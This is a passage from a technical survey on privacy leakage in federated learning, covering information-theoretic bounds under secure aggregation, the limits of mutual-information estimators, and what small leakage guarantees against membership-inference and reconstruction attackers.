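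Yagli and colleagues measure the leakage from only the latest global model. This understates what clients can learn, because they see every global model. In the multi-round version of the Gaussian example, the global model is the running mean of all the data so far. With ten clients and ten new records per client in each round, the model after round ten is the mean of 1,000 records and leaks 0.0005 nats about each. But someone who also has the model from round nine can compute 10Ŵ₁₀ − 9Ŵ₉, the mean of the 100 records added in round ten. This leaks 0.0050 nats about each of those records, ten times as much.

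Clients usually train on the same records repeatedly, so each term of the sum can add leakage about the same record. Elkordy and colleagues' bound for T rounds is T times their single-round bound. They treat the clients' gradients as independent given the last global model, which holds exactly with fresh data but only approximately when clients reuse their records.

A later round can also reveal much more than an earlier one. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) describes three clients who take part in pairs: clients 1 and 2 in the first round, 2 and 3 in the second, and 1 and 3 in the third. Suppose the clients' models have stopped changing, and one weight is 3 for client 1, 5 for client 2 and 9 for client 3. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sums 8, 14 and 12. No single sum reveals a client's weight, but after the third round the server can work out client 1's as (8 + 12 −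 14)/2 = 3, and the others in the same way. The paper proposes choosing the participants of each round so that no combination of the sums isolates fewer than a set number of models.

### When only some clients take part

Real systems usually pick a subset of the clients for each round. Yagli and colleagues could not find a formula for the leakage in this case, so they plotted it for the Gaussian example with ten clients. The leakage equals that of the one-round version when all ten are active, and it is lower when fewer are active.

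This result depends on the attacker not knowing who took part. Yagli and colleagues' definition gives the attacker the client's other records but not the list of active clients, so the attacker cannot tell whether the target's data are in the average at all. The server does know, since it picks the clients. If A of K clients are active in one round and the attacker knows which, the average leakage about a record is

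(A/K) · ½ ln( 1 + 1/(n(A−1)) )

For ten clients with ten records each, this is 0.0055 nats when all are active, 0.0062 with five, 0.0095 with two, and infinite with one. With fewer active clients, each client is exposed less often, but when it is exposed, fewer others hide it.

Elkordy and colleagues' bound shows the same tradeoff for secure aggregation over many rounds. They multiply the bound for one round, which is roughly inversely proportional to the number of active clients, by the number of rounds the client joins. If ten of 100 clients are active at a time, a client joins a tenth of the rounds, but the bound for each of those rounds is 11 times as high as with all 100 active. The total is therefore about 10% higher than if every client joined every round.

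### Medians and other robust rules

A single malicious client can shift an average arbitrarily far by sending an extreme update. Some servers therefore use robust rules, such as taking the median of the clients' values for each weight. The data processing inequality still holds for these rules, but they can remove much less information than averaging does.

With an odd number of clients, the median is exactly one client's value. In *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?*, Yu, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) study networks that compute nonlinear functions such as the median without a central server, while an attacker reads every message and controls some of the participants. They prove that if the result is exact, the attacker always learns who holds the median and whether everyone else's value lies above or below it. If a participant's value could change without changing the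 messages, the result would also have to stay the same. But any change to the median holder's value would change the result, so only their true value fits the messages, which identifies them as the median holder.

In simulations by Yu and colleagues with 15 participants, the median holder's value was always fully revealed, and among the other participants, those with values close to the median were the most exposed. Their protocol could avoid this additional leakage when computing the maximum, but avoiding it for the median would have required knowing beforehand which participants' values were above the median and which were below.

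If a trusted party published only the median, the attacker would not know whose value it was. The leakage would still have no upper limit for real numbers, because the output has a 1/K chance of being exactly any given client's value. This resembles the "name-and-shame" algorithm, with 1/K in place of δ. With 11 clients, storing the values with 11 more bits of precision adds about one bit of leakage about each client. An average of 11 normally distributed values leaks about 0.05 nats about each, however precisely the computer stores them. In a model with a million weights, taking the median of each weight across 11 clients would publish about 90,000 exact weights from each client, without naming the client.

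Krum, another robust rule, adds up the squared distances from each client's update to its nearest neighbours and selects the client with the smallest total. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) notes that the result is that client's complete update. If Krum picked one of the ten clients in the Gaussian example at random, the average unconditional leakage about a record would be 0.0053 nats, almost the same as the 0.0050 from averaging. But all of the leakage would be about the selected client's records, and anyone who knew nine of them could compute the tenth.

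A trimmed mean drops the few highest and lowest values and averages the rest. The protocol that Yu and colleagues analyse computes it from the overall average and the extreme values, so the protocol reveals the values that the trimmed mean excludes and who holds them. Their formula for the minimum leakage applies to computing the trimmed mean this way, not to an output that contains only the trimmed mean.

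Robust rules also need more noise for DP. DP algorithms usually shorten each client's update to a maximum length C and add noise in proportion to how far one client can shift the result. Changing one client's data can shift an average of K updates by at most 2C/K. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can shift the result of Krum or the median by 2C, so with 100 clients these rules need 100 times as much noise as averaging does. In the paper's algorithm, a trusted server first blends each client's update with the server's previous noisy result. Each client then controls only part of its input to the robust rule, so the server can add less noise.

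### Hierarchical networks

Large federations often have an intermediate level. Clients send their updates to a regional aggregator, such as a mobile base station or a national coordinator for hospitals, and the aggregator sends only the combined update to the central server. An observer above the regional level therefore sees only the sum of each region's updates, which conceals individual updates less well when the region has few clients.

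Rangwala and colleagues bound how much such an observer can learn about one property of a client's dataset: the share of its records in a sensitive class, such as patients with a certain diagnosis, rounded to one of 20 levels. Each client limits the length of its update to C and adds normal noise with standard deviation σC to each entry. For a region of m equally large clients with the same σ, the information about the share after T rounds is at most

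T · 2/(mσ²) + ℓ

or the entropy of the share, if that is smaller. The first part comes from the noisy updates. Replacing a client's whole dataset can move its update by at most 2C, and the noise of all m clients in the region hides this change. The second part, ℓ, is what the other clients' data already reveal about the share, because clients in the same group tend to resemble each other. More noise cannot reduce it.

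An attacker cannot learn more about the share than its entropy, so the bound is useful only if it is below the entropy. In Rangwala and colleagues' experiments, the entropy was 2.23 nats and ℓ was about 0.85, so the updates' part had to stay below 1.38 nats. For ten rounds and a region of four clients, a σ of 1 would make this part 5 nats, too much for the bound to be useful. The actual noise in that setting was about 13 times C per entry, which reduced the part to 0.03 nats and the whole bound to 0.88. Nearly all of this bound comes from ℓ, which Rangwala and colleagues calculated from an assumed model of how similar the clients are.

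A bound can also pass the test too easily, because rounding the share to more levels raises its entropy. Rangwala and colleagues therefore repeated the test with as few as four levels, where the entropy is 1.33 nats, and the bound still passed.

All of this assumes that clients trust their regional aggregator, which sees each update separately, masked only by that client's own noise. Rangwala and colleagues propose lowering the noise in large regions, where each update is combined with more others, until every region has the same bound against observers above it. In one of their experiments, the largest region had 60 clients. If the updates' part of the bound were 0.03 nats for an observer above that region, it would be 60 times as high, or 1.8 nats, for the regional aggregator. That is more than the test's maximum of 1.38, so the bound gives these clients no protection against their own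 aggregator. Secure aggregation within the region would solve this, because the aggregator would then see only the sum.

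## Leakage under secure aggregation: bound and measurements

Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates, but each update affects that sum. Elkordy and colleagues bound how much the sum reveals about one client's update in a round of FedSGD. Their attacker knows the earlier global models but none of the clients' data, so the bound is on unconditional leakage. It covers the client's whole update, whereas most of the Gaussian examples so far concerned a single record. By the data processing inequality, it also limits what the sum reveals about the batch of records used to compute the update.

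### Deriving the bound

Let x(k) be client k's update, the average gradient over a batch of B records. To someone who knows x(K), the only uncertainty left in the sum comes from the other K − 1 updates. If the updates are independent given the global model, then

I( x(K) ; x(1)+…+x(K) ) = h( x(1)+…+x(K) ) − h( x(1)+…+x(K−1) )

where h is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities, with an integral in place of the sum. The leakage is the amount of entropy that one more update adds to the sum of the others.

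Suppose each update is a single normally distributed number with variance σ². The two sums then have variances Kσ² and (K−1)σ². A normal variable with variance v has differential entropy ½ ln(2πe·v), so the difference between the two entropies is ½ ln(K/(K−1)). This difference does not depend on the size of the updates, because σ cancels as it did in the Gaussian-mean example.

A real update has thousands or millions of entries, but many of them move together. The rank d* of the gradient's covariance matrix counts the linearly independent directions in which the gradient varies, and for normal updates each direction contributes the same amount:

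(d*/2) ln( K/(K−1) )

For example, a linear classifier for MNIST digits has 7,850 parameters, but the gradients for its ten classes always sum to zero. Nine of them determine the tenth, so d* is at most 7,065, and pixels that are black in every image reduce it further.

With d* = 1,000, the formula gives 347 nats per round for two clients, 52.7 for ten, 25.6 (37 bits) for 20, 5.0 for 100 and 0.5 for 1,000. When the number of clients K is large, the value is close to d*/(2K).

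Real gradients are only roughly normal, so the bound needs a correction. For a given covariance, no distribution has a higher entropy than the normal one, which limits the entropy of the sum of K updates from above. An entropic central limit theorem limits the entropy of the other K − 1 updates from below. It states that the entropy of a sum of m independent, identically distributed terms, rescaled to a fixed variance, falls short of the normal value by at most a constant divided by m. Here m is (K−1)B, because each update is already an average over B records. The result is

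I( x(K) ; x(1)+…+x(K) ) ≤ (d*/2) ln( K/(K−1) ) + C·d*/((K−1)B)

where C depends on the shape of the gradient's distribution. Only the correction shrinks as the batch grows. A larger batch makes every client's update less variable by the same factor, so the other updates hide it no better than before. It does dilute each record, because the same leakage now covers more of them.

### Where the assumptions fail

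The theorem assumes that all clients draw their records from one distribution. Hospitals with different patients and phones with different owners violate this assumption. Elkordy and colleagues note that the limit theorem also holds for independent clients with different distributions, though the formula is more complicated. If one of the 20 clients in the example has gradients with ten times the standard deviation of the others', its Gaussian term rises from 25.6 to 917 nats, while each other client's falls to 4.2 nats.

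The theorem also assumes that the gradient is independent under whitening, meaning that its entries are fully independent after whitening. Whitening shifts, rotates and rescales a random vector so that its entries have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated, which is a much weaker condition than independence. Elkordy and colleagues support the assumption by citing two models of gradient noise from the literature on image classifiers, normal and α-stable. Normal noise satisfies the assumption, but α-stable noise has infinite variance unless it is normal, so it violates the theorem's requirement of a finite fourth moment.

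Simple models can violate the assumption too. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photos, the gradient's covariance can have rank up to 27,657. But each photo has only 3,072 pixel values, and a function of 3,072 numbers and a label cannot produce 27,657 independent continuous values.

A second version of the theorem replaces independence with the requirement that the gradient's density fall away from its peak at least as fast as a standard normal density. Such a density has a variance of at most one in every direction, and exactly one in every direction only if it is standard normal. Since whitening sets the variance to one, this version, as stated, covers only normal gradients.

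The limit theorem also requires each entry to have a finite relative entropy to a normal variable, a condition that *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) states explicitly. Discrete quantities do not meet this condition. Suppose each of 20 clients sends one of a million real numbers, all equally likely, and no two different sets of 20 numbers have the same sum. The sum then reveals which 20 numbers the clients sent, but not who sent each one. It leaks ln(1,000,000) − ln 20 ≈ 10.8 nats about each client's number, whereas the Gaussian formula gives 0.026. Stored images are discrete, and a client with a fixed dataset can send only as many different gradients as it can form batches.

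The cascading attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi illustrates the same problem. It recovered 99.7% of the images from the gradient of a batch of 64. The sum of two clients' gradients, each for 32 images, is twice the gradient of a batch of 64, so secure aggregation between two such clients would hide only which images belonged to which client, leaving at most 61 bits of uncertainty about a client's whole batch. The theorem's bound does not help here, because d* can be very large for a network of that size.

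Finally, the noise models behind the independence assumption require a smooth loss. Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes networks with ReLU or max-pooling, including the single-layer ReLU network in their own experiments. If only one client's records activate a ReLU neuron, the sum exposes that client's values for that neuron. Sami and Güler show in *Sparsity-Based Secure Gradient Aggregation for Resource-Constrained Federated Learning* that conventional secure aggregation can also reveal sensitive data when clients send only a small fraction of their entries to save bandwidth.

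### Rounds, dropouts and client sampling

The bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the Gaussian term for 20 clients and d* = 1,000 reaches about 2,560 nats after 100 rounds. Leakage about a client's dataset cannot exceed the entropy of that dataset, so the bound is uninformative once it exceeds that entropy, which can happen in long training.

If five of the 20 clients drop out and five others collude with the server, only ten clients' updates still hide one another, and the Gaussian term for a round doubles to 52.7 nats. The term is infinite if only one honest client remains.

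When the server picks A of the K clients at random in each round, a client's total depends on how many rounds it joins. Elkordy and colleagues give that number as A/K, which is less than one however long training lasts, but over T rounds it should average T·A/K. With 500 rounds and ten of 100 clients active in each, a client joins about 50 rounds and its Gaussian term is about 2,630 nats.

### The measurements

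To test the bound, Elkordy and colleagues divided the 60,000 training images of MNIST and the 50,000 of CIFAR-10 equally among 50 clients, giving each client 1,200 MNIST or 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On each dataset they trained a linear classifier, a single-layer ReLU network and a larger network. The largest of these models had about 90,000 weights. They used FedSGD, FedAvg and FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises local models for moving far from the global one.

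In each round, every client shuffled its images, computed an update from the current global model, and contributed it to the sum. Repeating this from the same global model gave many pairs of one client's update and the corresponding sum. The researchers then estimated the mutual information between the two with MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator. It relies on an inequality by Donsker and Varadhan, which holds for any bounded function f:

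I(X;Y) ≥ E[ f(X,Y) ] − ln E[ e^f(X,Y′) ]

E stands for the average, and Y′ has the same distribution as Y but is independent of X. The function f scores pairs, and the right-hand side is large if true pairs (X, Y) score high and mismatched pairs (X, Y′) score low. For the bit that passes through a channel with 10% errors, scores of ln 1.8 for equal bits and ln 0.2 for unequal ones give exactly the true mutual information, 0.368 nats. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give only 0.28 nats. In MINE, f is a neural network trained to make the right-hand side as large as possible. Elkordy and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and trained it for 1,000 steps.

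The reported leakage is a share of the entropy of the client's data, which was also estimated with MINE, at 567 bits for an MNIST image and 1,403 bits for a CIFAR-10 image. With more than 20 clients, the share leaked per round was lower than the values in this table.

| Protocol and dataset | Reported level | Compared with the entropy of | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD, MNIST | 2% | a batch of 32 images | 363 |
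| FedSGD, CIFAR-10 | 5% | a batch of 32 images | 2,245 |
| FedAvg, MNIST | 0.1% | 1,200 images | 680 |
| FedAvg, CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 1,000 images | 1,403 |

Two percent of the estimated entropy of an MNIST batch is almost two thirds of that of one image, and 5% for a CIFAR-10 batch is more than that of one and a half images. The percentages do not show whether the leakage is spread over the batch or concentrated in a few records. The percentages for FedAvg are much smaller, mainly because the researchers divide by the entropy of the client's whole dataset. In bits, they found its leakage comparable to that of FedSGD.

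The percentages also make the batch-size results hard to interpret. With more than 20 clients under FedSGD, the share of the batch's entropy that leaked fell from around 4% for batches of 16 MNIST images to less than 1% for batches of 256. But the batch's entropy grew by a factor of 16. Four percent of the entropy of 16 images is 363 bits, and if the leakage had stayed at that level, the share would still have fallen to 0.25%. The result fits the Gaussian term, which does not depend on batch size, as well as it fits a real reduction in leakage.

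Other trends matched the theory. Leakage fell as the number of clients increased, and it grew more slowly than the number of weights in the model. It also fell with more clients when Elkordy and colleagues gave the clients different mixes of classes, and when they used FEMNIST, a dataset of characters from 3,500 writers, with one writer per client. In FedAvg, leakage rose with the number of passes over the local data, but at a decreasing rate.

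They measured accumulation over rounds separately, by generating new datasets for one client and estimating the mutual information between the client's dataset and the global updates from all rounds together. For the linear models, this leakage grew linearly with the number of rounds. FedSGD leaked less per round than FedAvg but needed more rounds to reach 85% accuracy on MNIST, so it leaked more in total, 0.11% of the dataset's entropy against 0.058% for FedAvg.

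In another test, they ran a reconstruction attack on the summed gradients of a single-layer network trained on MNIST. As the number of clients grew, the quality of the recovered images fell at almost the same rate as the estimated leakage.

They also added differential privacy (DP) noise to the sum. With two clients, going from negligible noise (ε = 5,000) to noise set for ε = 5 cut the leakage from 0.234% to 0.056%. With 1,000 clients, the same change cut it only from 0.046% to 0.034%. The model's accuracy was below 50% at ε = 10 and above 90% at ε = 5,000. Elkordy and colleagues present this as a reason to rely on many clients instead of noise. But ε = 5,000 gives no meaningful guarantee, and the comparison holds only for the average leakage they measured. *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* instead tests the sum's privacy in the worst case.

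The experiments give no values of d* or C for any model, so they can test the trends that the theorem predicts but not the size of the bound.

### What the estimates can support

MINE needs samples, and Elkordy and colleagues do not state how many they used. The number matters a great deal. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no method can certify a large mutual information from a realistic number of samples. Suppose a method turns N samples, with N at least 50, into a lower bound that is correct with 99% probability whatever the distribution. Then with at least 96% probability, the bound it reports is at most

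2 ln N + 5 nats

That is 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. A method would need more than 10⁵³ samples to certify 363 bits.

The proof compares two distributions that are indistinguishable from N samples. In the first, a quantity has a vast number of possible values, so the samples are almost all different. In the second, the rarer values come from a pool of only about 150·N² values in total, and the samples look the same. The entropy of the second distribution is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. An estimate that must be valid for both distributions therefore cannot exceed this limit.

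For the inequality behind MINE, the limit comes from the average of e^f over mismatched pairs, which very rare pairs with high scores can dominate. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of never appearing in N samples, so a valid estimate has to allow for high-scoring pairs that the sample missed. This alone caps the certified value at ln N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same cap for estimators that have samples from both distributions. Belghazi and colleagues, who introduced MINE, had claimed that a moderate number of samples was enough. McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to an error in the proof, which applied an inequality for bounded quantities to f instead of e^f, whose range is exponentially larger.

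These limits do not show that an estimate is wrong, and a method that assumes something about the distribution can escape them. But in one case among the FedSGD measurements, the estimate is too high. The global model and the client's 1,200 images stayed fixed while the researchers collected samples, so only the choice of batch could change the update. There are about 2¹¹⁹ ways to choose 16 images out of 1,200, which caps the information in the update at 119 bits. The reported share of around 4% amounts to 363 bits. For CIFAR-10 the cap is 115 bits, and the reported 12% amounts to about 2,700 bits. The estimates might still be reasonable for clients that draw fresh images from a much larger population, but the samples could not have distinguished such clients from this one.

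The FedAvg measurements have a different problem. Each client used all of its images for every sample, so only their order varied. The estimate therefore reflects the order of the images rather than their content. The test of accumulation over rounds avoids this problem because the client's dataset changed between samples.

An estimate can also be too low, which is the more dangerous error for privacy. MINE maximises a lower bound, so a scoring network that is too small or poorly trained misses some of the leakage even with unlimited samples. In *A Quantitative Metric for Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the mutual information between a client's batch and its own gradient, without secure aggregation, to warn the client before it uploads a risky gradient. They tested a logistic regression on census records with 14 attributes per person. A conventional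 three-layer scoring network diverged in every configuration they tried, even with a batch of one. Training converged when they replaced it with a network that processes each record together with the gradient, using the same weights for every record, and then combines the results.

Liu and colleagues' estimates fell with larger batches and added noise, while the error of a reconstruction attack rose. The estimates also fell during training, which the researchers attribute to the model having less left to learn from each record. But multiplying a gradient by a nonzero constant does not change the information it carries. With a batch of one, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the record exactly at any stage of training, unless both are zero. The gradient then leaks the whole record throughout training, so a declining estimate would reflect the difficulty of measuring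 small gradients. The researchers tested the decline with batches of three, where the ratio gives only a mixture of the records.

McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating the two entropies in I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) separately. For each, they train a model to predict the data and use its average log loss, which is never below the true entropy. In their experiments, this came closer to the true mutual information than lower-bound methods did. But the difference between two overestimates can be too high or too low, so, like a lower bound, it cannot certify that a client's leakage is small.

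### Adding the updates by radio

Phones that transmit at the same time on the same frequencies can let their signals add up in the air, which saves bandwidth when there are many clients. *Rethinking Federated Learning Over the Air* treats this as a form of secure aggregation, since the server receives only a sum, distorted by fading and receiver noise. The paper extends the bound to this setting. With identically distributed clients, where σᵢ² is the variance of one client's signal in direction i and σ_z² that of the receiver noise, the Gaussian term becomes

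½ Σᵢ ln( (Kσᵢ² + σ_z²) / ((K−1)σᵢ² + σ_z²) )

The noise adds to both variances, so it always lowers the leakage, but not by much unless it is very strong. With 20 clients, d* = 1,000 and noise as strong as one client's signal, the term falls from 25.6 to 24.4 nats. To halve the term, the noise must be as strong as all 20 signals together.

The extended theorem covers independent clients with different distributions. It still requires independent gradient entries, and the paper suggests that preprocessing such as random sign flips could provide them. Flips can remove correlations, but uncorrelated entries may still depend on each other. The argument also relies on the signals mixing evenly at the receiver. Clients adjust their transmission power to their distance from the server, so an eavesdropper next to one client would receive its signal much more clearly than the others.

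### Queries on subsets of clients

Zhang and colleagues apply the bound to a server that requests more than one sum per round. They want to find out which clients fine-tuned a language model on documents whose licence forbade it. The documents' owner has marked them with a hidden statistical pattern, which a model picks up in training. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so for each client the server requests M sums over random groups that include the client and M over random groups that do not. The average of the first set minus the average of the second equals the client's update plus noise from the other clients. With ten clients, three of which had used marked documents, the method identified all three and no others after five rounds.

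For N other clients in each group, the bound on the leakage from one such estimate is

(d*/2) ln( 1 + 1/(aN) ) + C·d*/(aN), with a = (1 − N/(K−1))/M

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as leakage of order d*/N, which leaves out M. In their main experiment, a matters more than N. With K = 10, N = 5 and M = 5, the product aN is 0.44, so the Gaussian term is 0.59 nats per direction. A single sum over all ten clients would leak 0.053 nats per direction, about a tenth as much.

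The bound also covers only the final estimate for one client, while the server sees every sum. In the main experiment, the server requests 100 sums per round, each over five or six of the ten clients, and knows who is in each group. For each weight, that gives 100 linear equations with ten unknowns, which almost certainly determine every client's update exactly. *Securing Secure Aggregation* describes the same leak across rounds with changing participants, but here it takes a single round. The protocol's minimum group size does not prevent it.

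### Learning without a server

Clients can also train without a central server by exchanging updates with their neighbours in a network and repeatedly averaging what they receive, until all of them hold roughly the same result. Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024) compare the leakage of this approach with that of a central server in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*. They measure the information that one honest-but-curious participant gains about another client's gradient, averaged over the other clients, assuming that gradients are independent and normally distributed. They rank four settings from most to least leakage: a central server without secure aggregation, decentralised learning without it, decentralised learning with it, and a central server with it.

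Without secure aggregation, a central server sees every gradient, while a participant in a decentralised network sees only those of its neighbours. The average leakage in the network is therefore the leakage to the server multiplied by the fraction of client pairs that are connected. This comparison makes sense only for gradients of finite precision, because a copy of a real number reveals infinitely many digits, which makes both leakages infinite for continuous gradients. It also doesn't account for each client showing its gradient to all of its neighbours instead of to one server.

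With secure aggregation, a participant can subtract its own gradient from the overall sum, which leaves the sum of the other K − 1 gradients and a leakage of ½ ln((K−1)/(K−2)) per direction. Ji and colleagues write an extra factor of 2πe inside the logarithm, but it cancels when one entropy is subtracted from the other. If the factor stayed, the leakage would approach 1.42 nats instead of zero as the number of clients grows. Their ranking is the same with or without the factor.

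In a network, a participant learns only the sum over its neighbours. With ten clients, four neighbours each and equal weights, a participant learns ½ ln(4/3) = 0.144 nats per direction about each neighbour and nothing about the other five clients. The average over all nine is 0.064 nats, slightly more than the 0.059 with a central server, but the leakage about each neighbour is more than twice the central-server figure. A client with a single neighbour is fully exposed to that neighbour.

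Ji and colleagues ran gradient inversion attacks on ten clients with MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the attacks produced recognisable images in the same order as the ranking. Pasquini and colleagues had earlier found that decentralisation brings no privacy benefit, but they assumed an uncompromised central server, which comes last in Ji and colleagues' ranking. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the server can be trusted.

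The analysis covers only the first exchange between neighbours. Averaging over a network takes many exchanges, and each gives a participant a new weighted sum of the same gradients, including those of clients several links away. These sums can be combined like the groups' sums above, so leakage over one round of training is higher than the single-exchange formulas give. *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) uses a broader measure, the mutual information between a client's private data and everything the attacker knows.

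## What a small mutual information guarantees against an attacker

People who supply data are likely to care more about how often an attacker would be right than about how many nats the weights leak. A bound on the leakage also bounds the attacker's success rate, but only on average.

### Choosing between two candidates

Suppose an attacker sees the weights W and two candidate records drawn independently from the same distribution, one of which was chosen by a fair coin flip for the training data. Guessing which one is a simple form of membership inference. As an example of the harm, Bai and colleagues note that someone who learns that a person's record helped to train a cancer model may infer that the person has cancer.

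Let P and Q be the distributions of W when the first or the second candidate was used. The best attacker picks the candidate that makes the observed weights more likely, and is right with probability ½ + ½·TV(P,Q). TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If M is the equal mixture of P and Q, the information that W gives about the coin is

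I(coin;W) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

M lies halfway between P and Q, so its total variation distance from each is ½·TV(P,Q). By Pinsker's inequality, a relative entropy is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. Therefore I(coin;W) is at least 2·(½·TV(P,Q))², and the attacker's success is at most ½ + √(I(coin;W)/2).

This holds for one pair of candidates. W depends on the pair and the coin only through the record Z that was used, so by the data processing inequality they cannot share more information with W than Z does. By the chain rule, the information about the coin for someone who knows the pair is then at most I(Z;W), the unconditional leakage. The square root is concave, so averaging over pairs gives

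average success ≤ ½ + √( I(Z;W)/2 )

In the Gaussian example with ten clients and ten records each, the unconditional leakage was 0.0527 nats from a local model and 0.0050 from the global model. The attacker is therefore right at most 66% of the time with the local model and 55% with the global one. The exact success rates are 57% and 52%, so the bound overstates the attacker's advantage by a factor of about two.

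The bound reaches 100% when the leakage is half a nat. A mean of 100 records leaks half a nat about each record once the records have about 100 independent coordinates. The same proof covers an attacker who knows the other records if the leakage is conditioned on those records. In the noiseless Gaussian example, this conditional leakage is infinite, so the bound gives no protection.

### Many candidates and reconstruction

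With N equally likely candidates, the classical tool is Fano's inequality. Once the attacker has made a guess, someone who wants to tell them the true record must say whether the guess was right, which takes at most ln 2 nats, and if it was wrong, which of the others is correct. The remaining uncertainty, ln N − I(Z;W), cannot exceed the cost of this message, so

success ≤ ( I(Z;W) + ln 2 ) / ln N

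The inequality is most useful when both the leakage and the number of candidates are large. If a record has 1,000 random bits and the weights leak 25.6 nats about it, an attacker recovers it exactly at most 3.8% of the time. The inequality is weak for small leakages. With 1,000 candidates, it allows a 10% success rate even when the weights leak nothing.

*An Extension of Fano's Inequality for Characterizing Model Susceptibility* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2020) extends Fano's inequality to an attacker who guesses the membership of many records at once. If each of 1,000 known candidates was used with probability one half, and the output leaks 100 bits about the selection, the attacker classifies all 1,000 correctly with probability at most 10%, and makes 100 or fewer errors with probability at most 19%. On three image datasets, the estimated information between a model's inputs and outputs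 correlated with attack success at 0.955 to 0.996. Such estimates can rank models by risk, but a correlation does not test the size of the bound.

A sharper result covers every kind of attack. Let p₀ be the best success rate of an attacker who has not seen the output, and p the rate of one who has. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, state it as

p ln(p/p₀) + (1−p) ln( (1−p)/(1−p₀) ) ≤ I(S;W)

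where S is the secret data. To prove it, run the attack on the real output, where it succeeds with probability p, and then on an output generated from an independent copy of the data, where it succeeds with probability at most p₀. Whether the attack succeeds is a computation on the data and the output together, and computation cannot increase the relative entropy between the real and the independent case, which is the mutual information.

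"Success" can mean anything that someone can check, such as reconstructing a photo well enough to recognise the face. Applied to a single record, the inequality gives these limits:

| Leakage (nats) | Prior success 1 in 2 | Prior success 1 in 1,000 | Prior success 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0050 | 55% | 0.56% | 0.09% |
| 0.0527 | 66% | 2.4% | 0.67% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 7.4% | 2.7% |

The attacker's chance of success stays low in the last column, but the relative increase can be large. At 0.0050 nats, a one-in-a-million guess could become almost 900 times as likely to succeed.

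### PAC privacy

PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy uses this inequality as a privacy guarantee. In the version that Zhu and colleagues study, a curator holds a pool of records and trains on a random selection that includes each record with probability one half. The curator adds enough noise to keep the information about the selection below a budget B. A budget of 0.25 nats limits the success rate of membership inference to 83.78%, and one of 2⁻¹⁰ nats limits it to 52.21%. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026), which applies the idea to databases, gives 84% for 1/4 and 53% for 1/128. The second figure looks like a slip, because the inequality gives 56% for 1/128, and 53% would need a budget of about 1/512.

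The curator randomly selects the records from a pool, so the guarantee does not depend on assumptions about how the records were generated. This answers an objection to leakage measures that assume a particular data distribution. However, the guarantee protects only which records were selected, since the attacker may know the whole pool.

The curator sets the noise by calculating or simulating how much the output varies between selections. If the output is a single number with variance λ, adding normal noise with variance λ/(2B) is enough to keep the mutual information within B. For B = 2⁻³², the noise would have a standard deviation about 46,000 times that of the output, which would ruin any output that changed noticeably with the selection. If every selection leads to the same output, λ is zero and no noise is needed. Zhu and colleagues therefore protect a model's predictions, which change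 much less than its weights. On CIFAR-10, with that budget per query, they reached 87.79% accuracy and limited membership inference to a 51.08% success rate after a million queries.

Users can choose each query after seeing earlier answers, so a second answer might reveal much more combined with the first than alone. The curator therefore tracks what an ideal attacker would infer about the selection from the answers so far, and sets the noise for the next answer accordingly. Zhu and colleagues prove that the leakage then grows only in proportion to the number of queries.

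They and *Residual-PAC Privacy* also convert information budgets into an "equivalent" ε, the value at which differential privacy (DP) gives the same limit on membership inference. For small δ, (ε,δ)-DP limits the success rate to about e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so 0.25 nats matches an ε of 1.6. The two guarantees match only on average membership success. By the same conversion, the global model in the Gaussian example would have an ε of 0.2, although it does not satisfy DP for any finite ε.

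Limiting inference also does not keep private text out of a model's output. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) applied the method to a language model. They drew 128 overlapping subsets from a private corpus, with each record in half of them, and trained a small add-on to a public model for each subset. The secret was which subset was the real one. They also forced some of the models to memorise a planted text. At one budget, the system still produced this text at the same rate whether or not the real subset's model had memorised it, and an attacker could not tell from the output which was the case. The guarantee covers what the output reveals about the selection, and an output can contain a record verbatim without revealing whether that record was selected.

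### What an average hides

Suppose a system uses the "name-and-shame" algorithm, which publishes each client's record with probability one in a million. If each record has 1,000 random bits, the leakage is 0.0007 nats per client, about a seventh of the leakage from the global model in the Gaussian example. But with 100 million clients, the system would publish the complete records of about 100 people. This failure is also possible under (0,δ)-DP with δ = 10⁻⁶, but not under ε-DP.

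Two systems with the same leakage can pose different risks. If a system reports a private bit but flips it 45% of the time, it leaks 0.0050 nats, and an attacker who sees the report is right 55% of the time but never certain. A system that reveals the bit exactly for 0.72% of people and reveals nothing about the rest leaks the same amount. Its attacker is right 50.4% of the time overall, but knows the bit with certainty for that 0.72%.

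Mutual information also averages over records. When the output is the mean of 100 normally distributed records, the information it gives about a particular record is the relative entropy between the output's distribution given that record and its overall distribution. This is close to z²/200 nats, where z is the number of standard deviations between the record and the population mean. The information averages 0.0050 nats over all records, but it is 0.125 nats for a record five standard deviations out, 25 times as much. A patient with a very unusual test result is therefore more exposed than the average patient.

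### Whether aggregation alone gives differential privacy

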